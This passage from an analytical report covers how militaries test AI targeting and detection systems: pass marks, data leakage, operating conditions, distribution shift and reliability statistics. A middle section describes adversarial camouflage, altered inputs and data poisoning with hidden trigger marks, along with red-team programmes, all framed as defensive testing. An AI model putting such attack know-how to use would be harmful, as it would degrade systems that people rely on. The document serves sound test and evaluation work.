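The contractor usually knows much more than the buyer about what a model has learned. If the training data include no snow, the contractor can find that out from its own files, but a buyer without access to those files may not think to set a pass mark for snow. According to the guidebook, contractors may treat training data as valuable intellectual property, particularly synthetic data they generated themselves, and withholding the data makes government testing longer and more extensive. The guidebook suggests that in some cases officials could invite bids with different levels of data sharing, which would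 let them compare the price of access with the testing it saves. DIU asks for documentation of models, training data and test data. It also invites vendors to offer their own benchmark results, and vendors will naturally pick benchmarks on which they do well.

### The dispute over missile accuracy

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, gives reasons to doubt that these difficulties would disappear with a purely physical metric, such as how far from its target a missile lands.

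The usual metric of missile accuracy, circular error probable, is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should fall. American crews estimated it partly by firing missiles with dummy warheads from California towards Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll about 7,500 kilometres away. In a war with the Soviet Union, the land-based missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, a path along which no crew had ever fired one.

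The path matters because a missile's instruments can measure thrust and drag but not gravity, so its guidance computer relies on a stored model of the Earth's gravity. If the model is slightly wrong along a route, every missile on that route misses in the same direction. Analysts call this shared error bias, as opposed to the random scatter of individual shots. Suppose half the warheads land within 200 metres of the centre of the cluster, but the centre is 500 metres from the target. The scatter is small, but at least half the warheads miss by 300 metres or more. Engineers can correct for an offset they see on a test range, but the critics argued that a correction worked out over the Pacific might be wrong over the Arctic, where winds on the way down could also differ.

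A miss of a few hundred metres, which made little difference in an attack on a city, mattered a great deal in an attack on a concrete silo. The New York Review of Books described a Defense Department scenario in which a surprise Soviet strike destroyed America's land-based missiles and left the president to choose between surrender and the loss of American cities. The department wanted a mobile missile, the MX, to avoid this danger, so the case for it rested partly on how accurate Soviet missiles were. According to Holland and Hoover, bias became prominent in the MX debate only very late, in 1981 and 1982.

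Defenders of the accuracy figures answered that the physics is the same over the Arctic. Surveys and satellites had mapped the Earth's gravity, laboratory tests had measured the instruments' errors, and engineers could calculate how much each error would contribute to the miss on any route. Arthur and Kemp (2025) make a modern calculation of this sort in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*. They simulate whole trajectories many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, and calculate how much gravity, the atmosphere and the instruments each contribute to the final miss.

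This is a strong answer, and it probably refutes the crude claim that Pacific tests revealed nothing about a war. But the engineer now has to assume that the calculation includes every error that matters, instead of assuming that a Pacific flight resembles an Arctic one. Flights can check the new assumption only on the routes that missiles actually fly. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, still lists accuracy and bias among the constraints on attacking an enemy's nuclear forces.

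Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's observation that people used the uncertainty to argue for aims as different as manned bombers, cancelling the MX and larger warheads. MacKenzie also described a "certainty trough". The people who produce a technical result know its weak points and have some doubts, those who rely on it from a distance are the most confident, and those committed to a rival technology are the least confident. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from a reading group, objects that this puts closeness to the work and political interest on one scale. The post sides with the defenders and describes many of the critics as simply playing politics. Even if some were, their motives have no bearing on whether the gravity model was right. The trough is still a useful warning for a buyer, because an official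 who reads only the contractor's summary relies on the result from a distance, where confidence tends to be highest.

### Readiness levels

Buyers who lack a good pass mark for performance often ask how mature a technology is instead. NASA devised technology readiness levels for space hardware. They run from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, through level 7, where a prototype has worked in an operational environment, to level 9, where the actual system has been proven in its operational environment.

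Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale does not fit AI. A model can reach level 7 in one demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also leave out the quality of the data, whether anyone can understand the model's reasoning, and whether its users trust it too much or too little. Browne and Bailey would keep the idea of stages but require a system to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria before deployment:

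- Alignment is the degree to which the system's behaviour fits its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. A weapon that circles while looking for targets must respect no-strike zones, for example.
- Justified confidence is evidence from varied and stressful tests that the system works reliably, within a level of risk acceptable for its use.
- Governance covers accountability, control over model versions, and monitoring after deployment.
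- Data readiness asks whether the training and test data are large, varied and accurate enough for the mission.
- Human readiness asks whether users know the system's limits and have procedures for working with it.

The criticism of the old scale is fair, though some of it applies to hardware as well. A readiness level records the setting in which something worked, but not how often. The five criteria would make a programme examine matters that a single demonstration can miss, but somebody still has to set a pass mark for each. On alignment, Browne and Bailey ask what counts as "aligned" enough and suggest a threshold such as no violations of certain constraints in extensive testing. On justified confidence, they accept that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on what the system does, so the buyer has to decide how the system will be used before anyone can set that pass mark.

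### Starting with imperfect metrics

The National Academies are less concerned about missing pass marks. They argue that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements is likely to cause unnecessary delays, and they offer Project Maven's approach as a better one. Maven's staff searched the department's existing requirements for units that needed help with drone video, then set testable measures for software that might help. Maven had no formal requirement for how well the models had to perform. After laboratory tests and live flights, its staff and the users agreed that a model was good enough if it performed adequately compared with the existing methods, which did not use AI. The users' feedback then shaped later versions.

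While a unit waits for a new system, it keeps using its old method and making that method's errors, which a test report seldom shows. The delay can also have causes unrelated to the AI. One speaker told the National Academies that rapid testing of an AI component stalled because flight tests of the system around it were late. How to weigh speed against evidence is a policy question, but a buyer who insists on a perfect metric may never get one, because some of what it needs to know comes only from use. The National Academies accept that settling for an imperfect metric can lead to specifications that are too broad and contracts that do not match what users need. Their remedy is constant discussion between developers, testers and users.

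Missile defence shows how the same approach can go wrong. Its supporters argued for decades that the United States should deploy a system early and learn by doing. The United States learned little from Safeguard, an earlier system, because Congress voted to shut it down in October 1975, just after the Army declared it operational. The George W. Bush administration used the argument again for a new system, which had 24 interceptors in Alaska and California by January 2008. Spinardi (2008) concludes that deployment made the testing easier instead of more realistic. After a series of failures, the Missile Defense Agency needed public successes, which harder tests would have put at risk.

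Maven's users could check the video every day, at little expense, to see what the model had missed. Nobody has used the interceptors against a real nuclear attack, so all the feedback came from a few expensive tests in front of an audience. Early metrics are likely to improve when errors are frequent, visible and inexpensive to detect, and when the people who revise the pass mark do not need the system to pass. DIU's tool meets the condition about errors only in part. Its operators could check each day whether it was tracking known satellites, and could tighten that pass mark within months, but they would get very few chances to check whether it attributed an attack to the right country.

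## Test data, operating conditions and enemy interference

The drone's model could reach a pass mark of 90% recall on one set of pictures and fall far short on another, so somebody has to decide which pictures the test will use, who may see them beforehand and which conditions they must include. An enemy who wants the model to fail will also try to change what the camera records.

### Four sets of data

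In its 2024 manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense separates the data for an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Who holds it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Adjusting the model's internal numbers; testers may not use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Developers | Checking how well the model is learning, and choosing settings such as the length of training |
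| Test | Developers and testers | Finding the finished model's capabilities and limits, with both sides using the same data |
| Independent test | Test organisations, which withhold it from developers | Judging how well the model would perform in operations |

Developers usually save many versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on the validation set, so the choice depends on what that set contains. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) wanted a detector that could recognise camouflaged military vehicles, but they chose among its versions using pictures of vehicles without camouflage. They list this as a weakness because the version that does best on uncamouflaged vehicles may not do best on camouflaged ones.

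The independent test set must not share any pictures with the other three. It has to represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for spurious or faulty inputs. It should mix familiar conditions with new ones and grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. Testers also get access to the developers' data because they need it to check for overlap.

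Setting pictures aside for an independent test set leaves developers with fewer to train on, which is a problem when pictures are scarce. Stein and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had 15 classes of vehicle but found usable camouflaged pictures for only seven. Secrecy rules can also limit training data. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that they routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt.

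### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model during development. In the simplest case, the same picture is in both the training set and the test set. Suppose 30% of the test pictures have a near-copy in the training set. If the model gets 99% of those right and 80% of the new ones, its score is 0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 80, or about 86%. In the field, where every picture is new, it would get 80%.

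Video makes it easy to put near-copies of training images into the test set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Thermal cameras under export restrictions often record fewer than nine frames a second, and recording software may repeat frames to fill a video that runs at 25. Splitting those frames at random would put exact copies into both the training and test sets. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) avoids this by using datasets that place each recording entirely in one set. In one dataset, the training video comes from a harbour and the test video from a university campus.

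Repeated testing also leaks information, even if developers never see the test pictures. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true recall of 80%, and testers score them on 400 vehicles. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, despite being no better than the rest. Real versions tend to share errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller. The manual's ban on sharing the independent set does not fully prevent this. Testers also have to limit how often they score new versions and how much they tell the contractor about each failure, or add new pictures faster than repeated use makes the old ones unreliable.

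A model can also learn a feature of the recording instead of the target. Lenhard and colleagues found that characters printed on the video, such as timestamps, caused false alarms, which suggests that their detector had learned to rely on them. Testers who use video from only one recorder may never discover this problem.

### Covering the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which there is test evidence. Testers start from the concept of employment, list the factors that could affect performance, and divide each into levels. For the drone, they might choose these:

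| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Height | 100, 300, 600 or 1,200 metres |
| Light | Noon, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, falling snow |
| Ground | Sand, grass, forest, snow |
| Vehicle | Car, truck, tank, missile launcher |
| Concealment | None, net, branches, half inside a barn |
| Camera angle | Overhead, steep, shallow, nearly level |
| Vehicle's state | Parked, moving, in a convoy, wrecked |

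Eight factors with four levels each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Flying the drone for ten minutes under each combination would take about 15 months of continuous flight.

Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual recommends, reduces the number of flights needed. Its usual form, pairwise testing, assumes that many faults appear when just two particular settings are combined, such as nets and dusk. There are 28 ways to choose two factors out of eight, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 448 pairs. Each flight fixes all eight factors, so it covers 28 pairs. Covering all 448 therefore takes at least 448 / 28 = 16 flights, and a practical plan takes a few dozen because some pairs inevitably repeat.

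A pairwise test plan can miss any fault that occurs only when three settings combine. The model may find vehicles under nets at dusk, under nets on snow, and on snow at dusk, but miss one under a net on snow at dusk. There are 3,584 combinations of three settings, and 30 flights can cover at most 1,680 of them, fewer than half. The manual's glossary describes combinatorial testing as a way to test "all possible interactions" of the inputs, which is far more than pairwise testing covers.

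Pairwise coverage also counts a pair of conditions as covered after one flight. One flight may not be enough for a trained model, which may find one truck under a net and miss the next. A single test is reasonable for ordinary software because it usually fails every time the same conditions recur. The number of repeats needed to support a claim must be calculated separately. Test plans also can't cover factors that nobody listed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told The Wire China that a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking on a vessel with a single camera. A tester who listed "rain" but not "wet lens" might miss this problem.

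Reporting test results separately for each condition shows where a system stops working reliably. Lenhard and colleagues trained a detector to find small drones in thermal video from CST Anti-UAV, a public dataset. On separate recordings from that dataset, it missed 54% of the drones overall, but the miss rate depended heavily on the background.

| Background | Share of training frames | Drones missed |
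|---|---|---|
| Water | 9% | 12% |
| Sky | 7% | 22% |
| Mountains | 16% | 51% |
| Jungle | 4% | 58% |
| Buildings | 43% | 64% |
| Urban areas | 21% | 68% |

Buildings filled 43% of the training frames and still gave one of the worst results, so more data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Surprisingly, the detector missed 34% of small drones but 69% of medium ones, probably because medium drones made up no more than 1% of the labelled examples. The test recordings contained no large drones, so an accurate map of the envelope would leave that cell empty, even if large drones seem easy to find.

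### When a test set is good enough

The manual calls for testers to define criteria for an adequate test and suggests two measures. The first is how far the test data differ from the training data, since testing on near-copies reveals little about how the system handles new data. The second is how closely the test data resemble data from the field, including whether the same features occur together in both.

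Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, give an example of the first kind of measurement. They used a simulator to make aerial pictures of a city in several kinds of weather, and compared sets of pictures by their Fréchet inception distance. A separate vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers. For each set, a program then works out the average list, μ, and a table, Σ, of how the numbers vary together. The distance between sets 1 and 2 is:

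|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr means the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same averages and variation, and grows as the sets become less alike.

The distance between training and test pictures is only a rough guide to a detector's performance. The fog training pictures were especially far from the mixed-weather test pictures, at a distance of 73.3, yet the detector trained on them did better on all three mixed-weather test sets than the one trained on clear pictures. The distance reflects how much the pictures differ, whether or not the differences affect how well a detector finds vehicles.

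The second idea is more important, because a test set of cartoons would differ greatly from the training data and still be useless. If the developers had collected excellent training data, a realistic test set should look much like it. Checking whether a test set is realistic requires pictures from the field, but an army preparing for a war that has not started has only exercises, other countries' wars and simulated pictures to compare with.

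### Measured losses

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Ngu and colleagues' clear-weather detector had an F1 score of 0.68 on new clear-weather pictures, but between 0.15 and 0.41 in mixed weather. Stein and colleagues' vehicle detector fell from a mean average precision of 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The camouflage result comes from 303 real photographs, mostly close-ups taken from the ground in which a person could still see the vehicle. The detector's main problem was telling similar vehicles apart.

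A detector can perform almost as well on one new dataset as on its own and fail on another. When Lenhard and colleagues moved their CST-trained detector to the harbour-and-campus dataset, its mean average precision hardly changed (0.732 against 0.747), and it beat the detector trained on that dataset. On a third dataset it fell to 0.010. That dataset shows heat in false colours instead of grey, which may explain part of the drop, though the scenes and camera positions also differ. The direction of the move also matters. Two cameras filmed the same drone flights, and a detector trained on the first camera's video scored 0.614 on the second camera's video, against 0.625 for the detector trained on that video. In the other direction, the detector trained on the second camera's video scored 0.459 on the first's, against 0.690 for the detector trained on the first's.

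The choice of model affected scores much less than the training data did. On CST, seven models trained on the same data scored between 0.648 and 0.759, while one model trained separately on five different datasets scored between 0.131 and 0.747. Buyers should probably ask about the training data first.

The best-known military figures concern Project Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item based on Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Nordot, also crediting Bloomberg, gives the same figures for recognising a tank and adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These percentages do not separate misses from false alarms. Manson says Maven's staff found accuracy hard to measure, partly because they had no human baseline, so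 the 84% is better read as one group's result than as a general standard.

Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's 2026 book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, although during one raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Manson told The Wire China that after the models had become good enough in deserts, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise objects in snow or to tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, and their scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. Scores began to recover after the US military collected new images and the vendors retrained the models, but an army may not have time for this in the first days of a war.

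These figures are now out of date. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written in 2026 by analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic improvement in the system's performance since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no new accuracy figure. Manson reports that a model for recognising Chinese warships became good enough to demonstrate to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, though its accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be".

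Vision models in general have also become much more robust. *LAION-C* (2025) compared them with people on deliberately distorted pictures. The best model far outperformed the best person on three kinds of distortion, including pictures partly covered by stickers or geometric shapes, and did about as well on three others. Pierson considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption, but warns that targeting models can quickly become obsolete if they learn from a fixed dataset while the enemy modifies its equipment. A model can be better than people at recognizing objects in distorted pictures and still fail to recognize a new launcher that was missing from its training data.

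### Decoys, camouflage, altered inputs and poisoned data

Snow can change a tank's appearance, but it falls whether or not a model is being used to detect the tank, whereas an enemy chooses changes because they defeat the model. The enemy can also try again if the first attempt fails.

Decoys lower a model's precision. If an army puts out ten inflatable trucks for every real one and the model marks both kinds equally often, at most one alarm in 11 can be right. Testers have to decide before the test how to score alarms on decoys. The model has correctly found something that looks like a truck, but artillery would still waste shells on it, so a test of the mission should count the alarm as false.

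Nets and branches meant to hide vehicles from people also lower the recall of models trained on too few examples of such camouflage. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures, which raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without hurting performance on uncamouflaged ones. Drawing simple black bars across the training pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so nearly half the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

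Other camouflage patterns are designed to fool the detection model itself. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that such patterns cut one detector's average precision from 99.5% to 38.2% in pictures that placed the vehicles in new locations, weather and seasons. The experiment used edited photographs, and a real painted vehicle with mud on it might fool the detector less.

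An attacker who can reach the data passing between the camera and the model can alter the image directly. This is harder to do in war than hanging a camouflage net, but the changes can be too small for the operator to notice.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. The National Academies warn that corrupted data could significantly reduce a model's performance, and that this would be particularly serious if nobody noticed. A poisoned model may also behave normally until an image contains a mark the attacker chose. An independent test set would not expose this unless some of its images happened to contain the mark, so testers also need to check where the training data came from. Many people may work on that data. During Maven's early labelling, according to Manson, bored military volunteers sometimes scrawled expletives on the images they were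 supposed to label. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Systems that retrain automatically during operations, which DIU prefers for its space-threat tool, give the enemy another way to poison the model, because the enemy controls part of what the sensors record.

### Scoring robustness

The attack success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 pictures, and an attack makes it fail on 270 of those 900. The attack success rate is 30%, and the model's accuracy under attack is 63%. Dividing by all 1,000 pictures would give 27%, and also counting the 100 original errors as successes would give 37%, so testers have to state which cases they count.

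One rate at one level of effort is not very informative, because almost any model fails if the attacker may do anything. Testers learn more by raising the effort step by step. In this hypothetical test, they cover more and more of each vehicle with a pattern designed to mislead the model:

| Share of the vehicle covered | Recall of model A | Recall of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 91% |
| 5% | 85% | 89% |
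| 10% | 60% | 84% |
| 20% | 30% | 55% |

Model A would do better in a test without an enemy, but model B does better once the enemy covers 5% of the vehicle. Testers should also repeat the trial with plain cloth. If plain cloth over 10% of the vehicle cuts model A's recall from 95% to 80%, then hiding part of the vehicle accounts for 15 points of the loss and the pattern itself for another 20. The developers could treat the 15-point loss as an ordinary gap in the training data.

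Effort can also mean how much the attacker knows about the model, how many times they can query it, or what share of the training data they control. These measures can't be converted into one another, so testers need a separate curve for each. Intelligence officers should judge which part of a curve matters, because they may know whether the enemy has captured one of the drones.

### Live-fire testing and DARPA's programmes

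Live-fire testing of most weapons means shooting at them, but the manual says that for AI it must also include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Interrogation means querying a system to obtain information, and evasion means deceiving it, for example with camouflage, so that it gives wrong results or fails to do its job. Testers must also consider the additional ways to attack a system through its data, model and sensors.

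The list is useful, but the manual doesn't specify a level of effort or a pass mark for any item. Its glossary also gives a confusing definition of "extraction": retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI. Security researchers generally use the term for copying a model or recovering its training data through queries. Two test teams could therefore follow the manual and run quite different tests.

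The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on these attacks. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, aimed to develop a theory of why models can be deceived, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and better ways to test those defences. Its published products include Armory, a software testbed that runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. Testers can use shared tools like these to check a developer's claims about a defence without relying on the developer's choice of attacks.

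The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on whole military systems rather than models alone. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, with the tools to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. This test is harder and more relevant because an attack that works on a stored picture may fail against a moving camera, and one that fools the model may not fool the operator.

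### Attacks nobody thought of

Sceptics object, with sound logic, that a test covers only the attacks the testers thought of, while the enemy can invent others. If a red team succeeds in 30% of its attempts, a more skilful enemy with the same resources could do better, so the figure is a minimum estimate of the system's weakness. If a red team never succeeds, the reason may be its own lack of skill rather than the system's strength.

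One reply is to let the red team adapt its attacks. A defence that stops known adversarial patches may fail against someone who knows how it works, so the red team should have the model, a description of its defences and enough time to design new attacks. This makes the estimate more realistic but does not remove the objection.

In its developmental guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends complementing physical tests with formal methods, which use rigorous mathematics. For some models, engineers can prove that no change to a given picture will alter the answer if every pixel stays within a small range of its original value. The proof covers every attack within that range, including those nobody has invented yet. But a net over a truck changes thousands of pixels by far more than that, and nobody has a complete mathematical description of everything an enemy might use to cover a vehicle.

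Some defences work without identifying the attack. Ngu and colleagues applied rules that reject suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian and a vehicle that overlap. On one of the mixed-weather test sets, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.35 to 0.62 and lowered its recall only from 0.27 to 0.25. They removed many false alarms without anyone identifying the cause, but they could not recover vehicles the detector had missed.

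The manual also tells test organisations to detect changes in the incoming data promptly and to support ways to switch off a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) treats detecting these changes as a problem of speed as well as accuracy, because a drone's onboard computer has little spare capacity. A monitor that takes a minute to detect a problem may be fast enough for a mapping flight but too slow for a drone locating targets for artillery, which could fire within that minute.

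## How many trials a claim needs

After choosing the test conditions, testers have to decide how many trials to run. Suppose the drone flies 20 missions and finds the enemy column every time. A drone that finds the column only 90% of the time would also do this about one time in eight, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. The testers therefore can't claim a 100% detection rate, and they need a way to work out what rate they can claim.

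### The zero-failure rule

Let *R* be the reliability the testers want to claim, meaning here the chance that the system succeeds in a single trial. A system whose true reliability is exactly *R* succeeds in all of *n* trials with probability *R*ⁿ, and a worse system does so less often. The testers want this probability to be small, so that a worse system is unlikely to pass by luck. If they want confidence *C*, they need:

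*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of failure-free trials:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 90% reliability at 95% confidence this is −2.996 / −0.105 = 28.4, so the testers need 29 trials.

| Reliability claimed | Trials for 80% confidence | Trials for 90% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
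| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The documentation for reliability, a Python library for such calculations, gives the same figure of 2,995. Each extra nine in the claimed reliability multiplies the number of trials by about ten, which makes live testing infeasible for failures as rare as those that matter in missile warning.

Solving the formula for reliability gives a lower confidence bound of (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*) after *n* trials without a failure. For 20 successes in 20 trials at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%.

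The rule of three avoids the logarithms. After *n* trials without failure, the failure probability *p* is at most about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The rule gives a bound of 1% for 300 trials and 15% for 20 trials, close to the exact 14% for 20.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the drone. No more than about 5% of systems with a reliability below 90% will pass the 29-trial test. The chance that a drone that passed is more than 90% reliable also depends on how reliable such drones usually are, so it may not be 95%.

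A test that allows no failures will often fail a good system. A drone with a true reliability of 98% would pass the 29-trial test only 56% of the time. If testers allow one failure, they need 46 trials to support the same claim, and the drone would pass 77% of the time. If they allow two, they need 61 trials, and it would pass 88% of the time.

### The Army's combat helmets

The US Army's helmet tests show how much the choice of test plan matters. The National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) reports that the Army originally fired 20 shots, five at each of four helmets, and allowed no penetrations. By the formula, passing this test shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of such shots would penetrate.

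DOT&E replaced the old test plan with 240 shots at 48 helmets and allowed up to 17 penetrations. It chose 17 so that helmets with a 10% chance of penetration per shot would pass no more than about 10% of the time. The old plan narrowly missed that standard and would have needed 22 shots to meet it.

The National Research Council recounts that Louise Slaughter, a member of Congress, wrote to the Secretary of Defense in 2012 that the new protocol posed "an unacceptably high risk". For helmets with a 10% chance of penetration, the two plans are about equally strict, so allowing 17 penetrations was less alarming than it sounded. But the new plan was worse at catching a decline from the quality of the Army's existing helmets, which shots penetrated about 0.5% of the time or less. If that rate rose tenfold to 5%, the helmets would still pass the new plan 95% of the time, compared with 36% for the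 old one. The Council feared that manufacturers would have less reason to keep quality up.

The larger sample of 240 shots was an improvement, but it could have supported a much stronger claim than the pass mark required. At the existing penetration rate, testers would expect about one penetration in 240 shots, which would put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 2%. As an alternative, the Council gave the example of a 77-shot test that allows one penetration. This test would pass helmets with a 0.5% penetration rate at least 90% of the time and helmets with a 5% rate no more than 10% of the time, but it would still pass helmets with a 2% rate more than half the time.

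### What the formula assumes

The zero-failure rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they are run under the conditions in which the unit will use the system, and that the system does not change. Even helmet tests do not fully meet these assumptions, because five shots at one helmet are not quite independent, and the Council considered counting helmets instead of shots. Trained models can depart much further from all three assumptions.

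Near-duplicate images are not independent trials. Suppose a model succeeds on 300 pictures, ten from each of 30 recordings. If the ten are so alike that the model gets either all or none of them right, the testers have only 30 independent trials, which support a claim of about 90% instead of 99%. If the ten are only partly alike, the supportable claim falls between those figures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies what an assessor can conservatively claim in such cases. Repeating a picture adds nothing if the model always gives the same output for it, but agents do need repeated trials because their answers vary between runs.

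Testers also choose their scenarios, often picking ones that are cheap, safe or especially difficult. Suppose the drone succeeds on all 29 flights, 27 in dry weather and two in rain, but the unit expects rain on one day in three. The two wet flights alone support a claim of only 22% reliability in rain. Supporting a separate 90% claim for each of 16 combinations of conditions would take 464 flights, 29 for each. Scenarios chosen because the model is likely to fail are good for finding faults, but the failure rate in them doesn't measure how often the model will fail in the field.

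Frequent updates violate the last assumption. If testers run 20 trials a week and developers update the model every week, the testers may have 300 successes and no failures after 15 weeks. But each version has had only 20 trials, so the results support a reliability claim of 86% for each version, rather than the 99% that 300 trials of a single version would support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

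### Changing several conditions at once

Designed experiments get more information from each trial. Suppose testers have 32 flights to learn how light, nets and height affect the distance at which the drone finds a truck. If they fly a baseline and then change one factor at a time, they have eight flights at each of four settings, so they estimate each effect by comparing eight flights with eight. If they fly all eight combinations of two levels per factor, four times each, they can compare 16 flights with 16 for every factor. This halves the variance of each estimate and also shows whether nets shorten the detection distance more at dusk.

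Testers can save more flights by using only half the combinations, but they may then confuse one effect with another. In this hypothetical example, height makes no difference, while a net at dusk does far more harm than a net or dusk alone:

| Light | Net | Height | Distance at which the drone finds the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | No | High | 8 km |
| Day | Yes | Low | 6 km |
| Dusk | No | Low | 7 km |
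| Dusk | Yes | High | 2 km |

The high flights average 5 km and the low ones 6.5 km, so the testers would wrongly conclude that flying high reduces the distance by 1.5 km. Flying the other four combinations would show the mistake.

The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook warns that AI may need test points closer together and over a wider range than these designs usually provide. It also repeats advice to prioritize unusual cases and conditions with little training data. Both steps require more flights, which offsets some of the savings from a designed experiment.

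### Stopping early

In a sequential test, testers check the running total after every trial and stop as soon as the result is clear enough. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* says contractors usually develop such tests to show compliance with military reliability specifications.

The classic method compares two possible reliabilities. Suppose the army would be happy with a drone that is 98% reliable and wants to reject one that is 90% reliable. It tolerates a 10% risk of rejecting the good drone and a 5% risk of accepting the bad one. Testers add ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.085 to a score for each success, which is slightly more likely from the good drone, and subtract ln(5) = 1.609 for each failure, which is five times as likely from the bad one. They accept the drone when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and reject it when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

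In the sequential test, a drone with no failures passes after 34 trials, and each failure adds about 19 to the number of successes it needs. Two failures in the first 13 trials are enough to reject it. A fixed-length test with the same risks would take 76 trials and allow three failures. The sequential test takes about 50 trials on average if the drone succeeds 98% of the time, and about 30 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

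These risks hold only if the testers set the limits beforehand. Testers who watch the results and stop whenever they look good will pass too many bad drones. The order of trials also matters, since a test that starts with day flights might end before anyone flies at night. Mixing the conditions from the start can reduce this problem.

### Pooling evidence from different sources

Bayesian methods start with a stated belief about how reliable a system is and update it with each result. They can combine live flights with evidence from developers and simulators, usually by giving the less realistic evidence less weight. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual tells operational testers to make the most of all relevant data, including contractors' tests and simulations, but it does not set the weights. In this hypothetical case, none of the trials produced a failure:

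| Source | Trials | Weight | Equivalent live flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government live flights | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Developer's flights | 60 | 1/2 | 30 |
| Simulator runs | 500 | 1/10 | 50 |

If the testers begin by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after *n* failure-free flights there is a 95% probability that the true value is above 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)). The 20 live flights alone give a lower bound of 87%. The pooled total of 100 gives 97%, and counting every trial at full weight gives 99.5%. The result therefore depends largely on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. If the simulator leaves out wet lenses, none of its 500 runs can show their effect on reliability, and running another 5,000 would not help.

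Pooling can also hide a conflict between the live flights and the other evidence. If the drone had failed on four of the 20 live flights, the weighted total would still be 96 successes in 100, even though the drone succeeded on only 80% of the live flights. A drone with a true reliability of 96% would fail four or more times in 20 flights in fewer than one test in 100. The testers should treat such a result as a sign that the other evidence is misleading and find out why before they combine anything.

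### Testing again after an update

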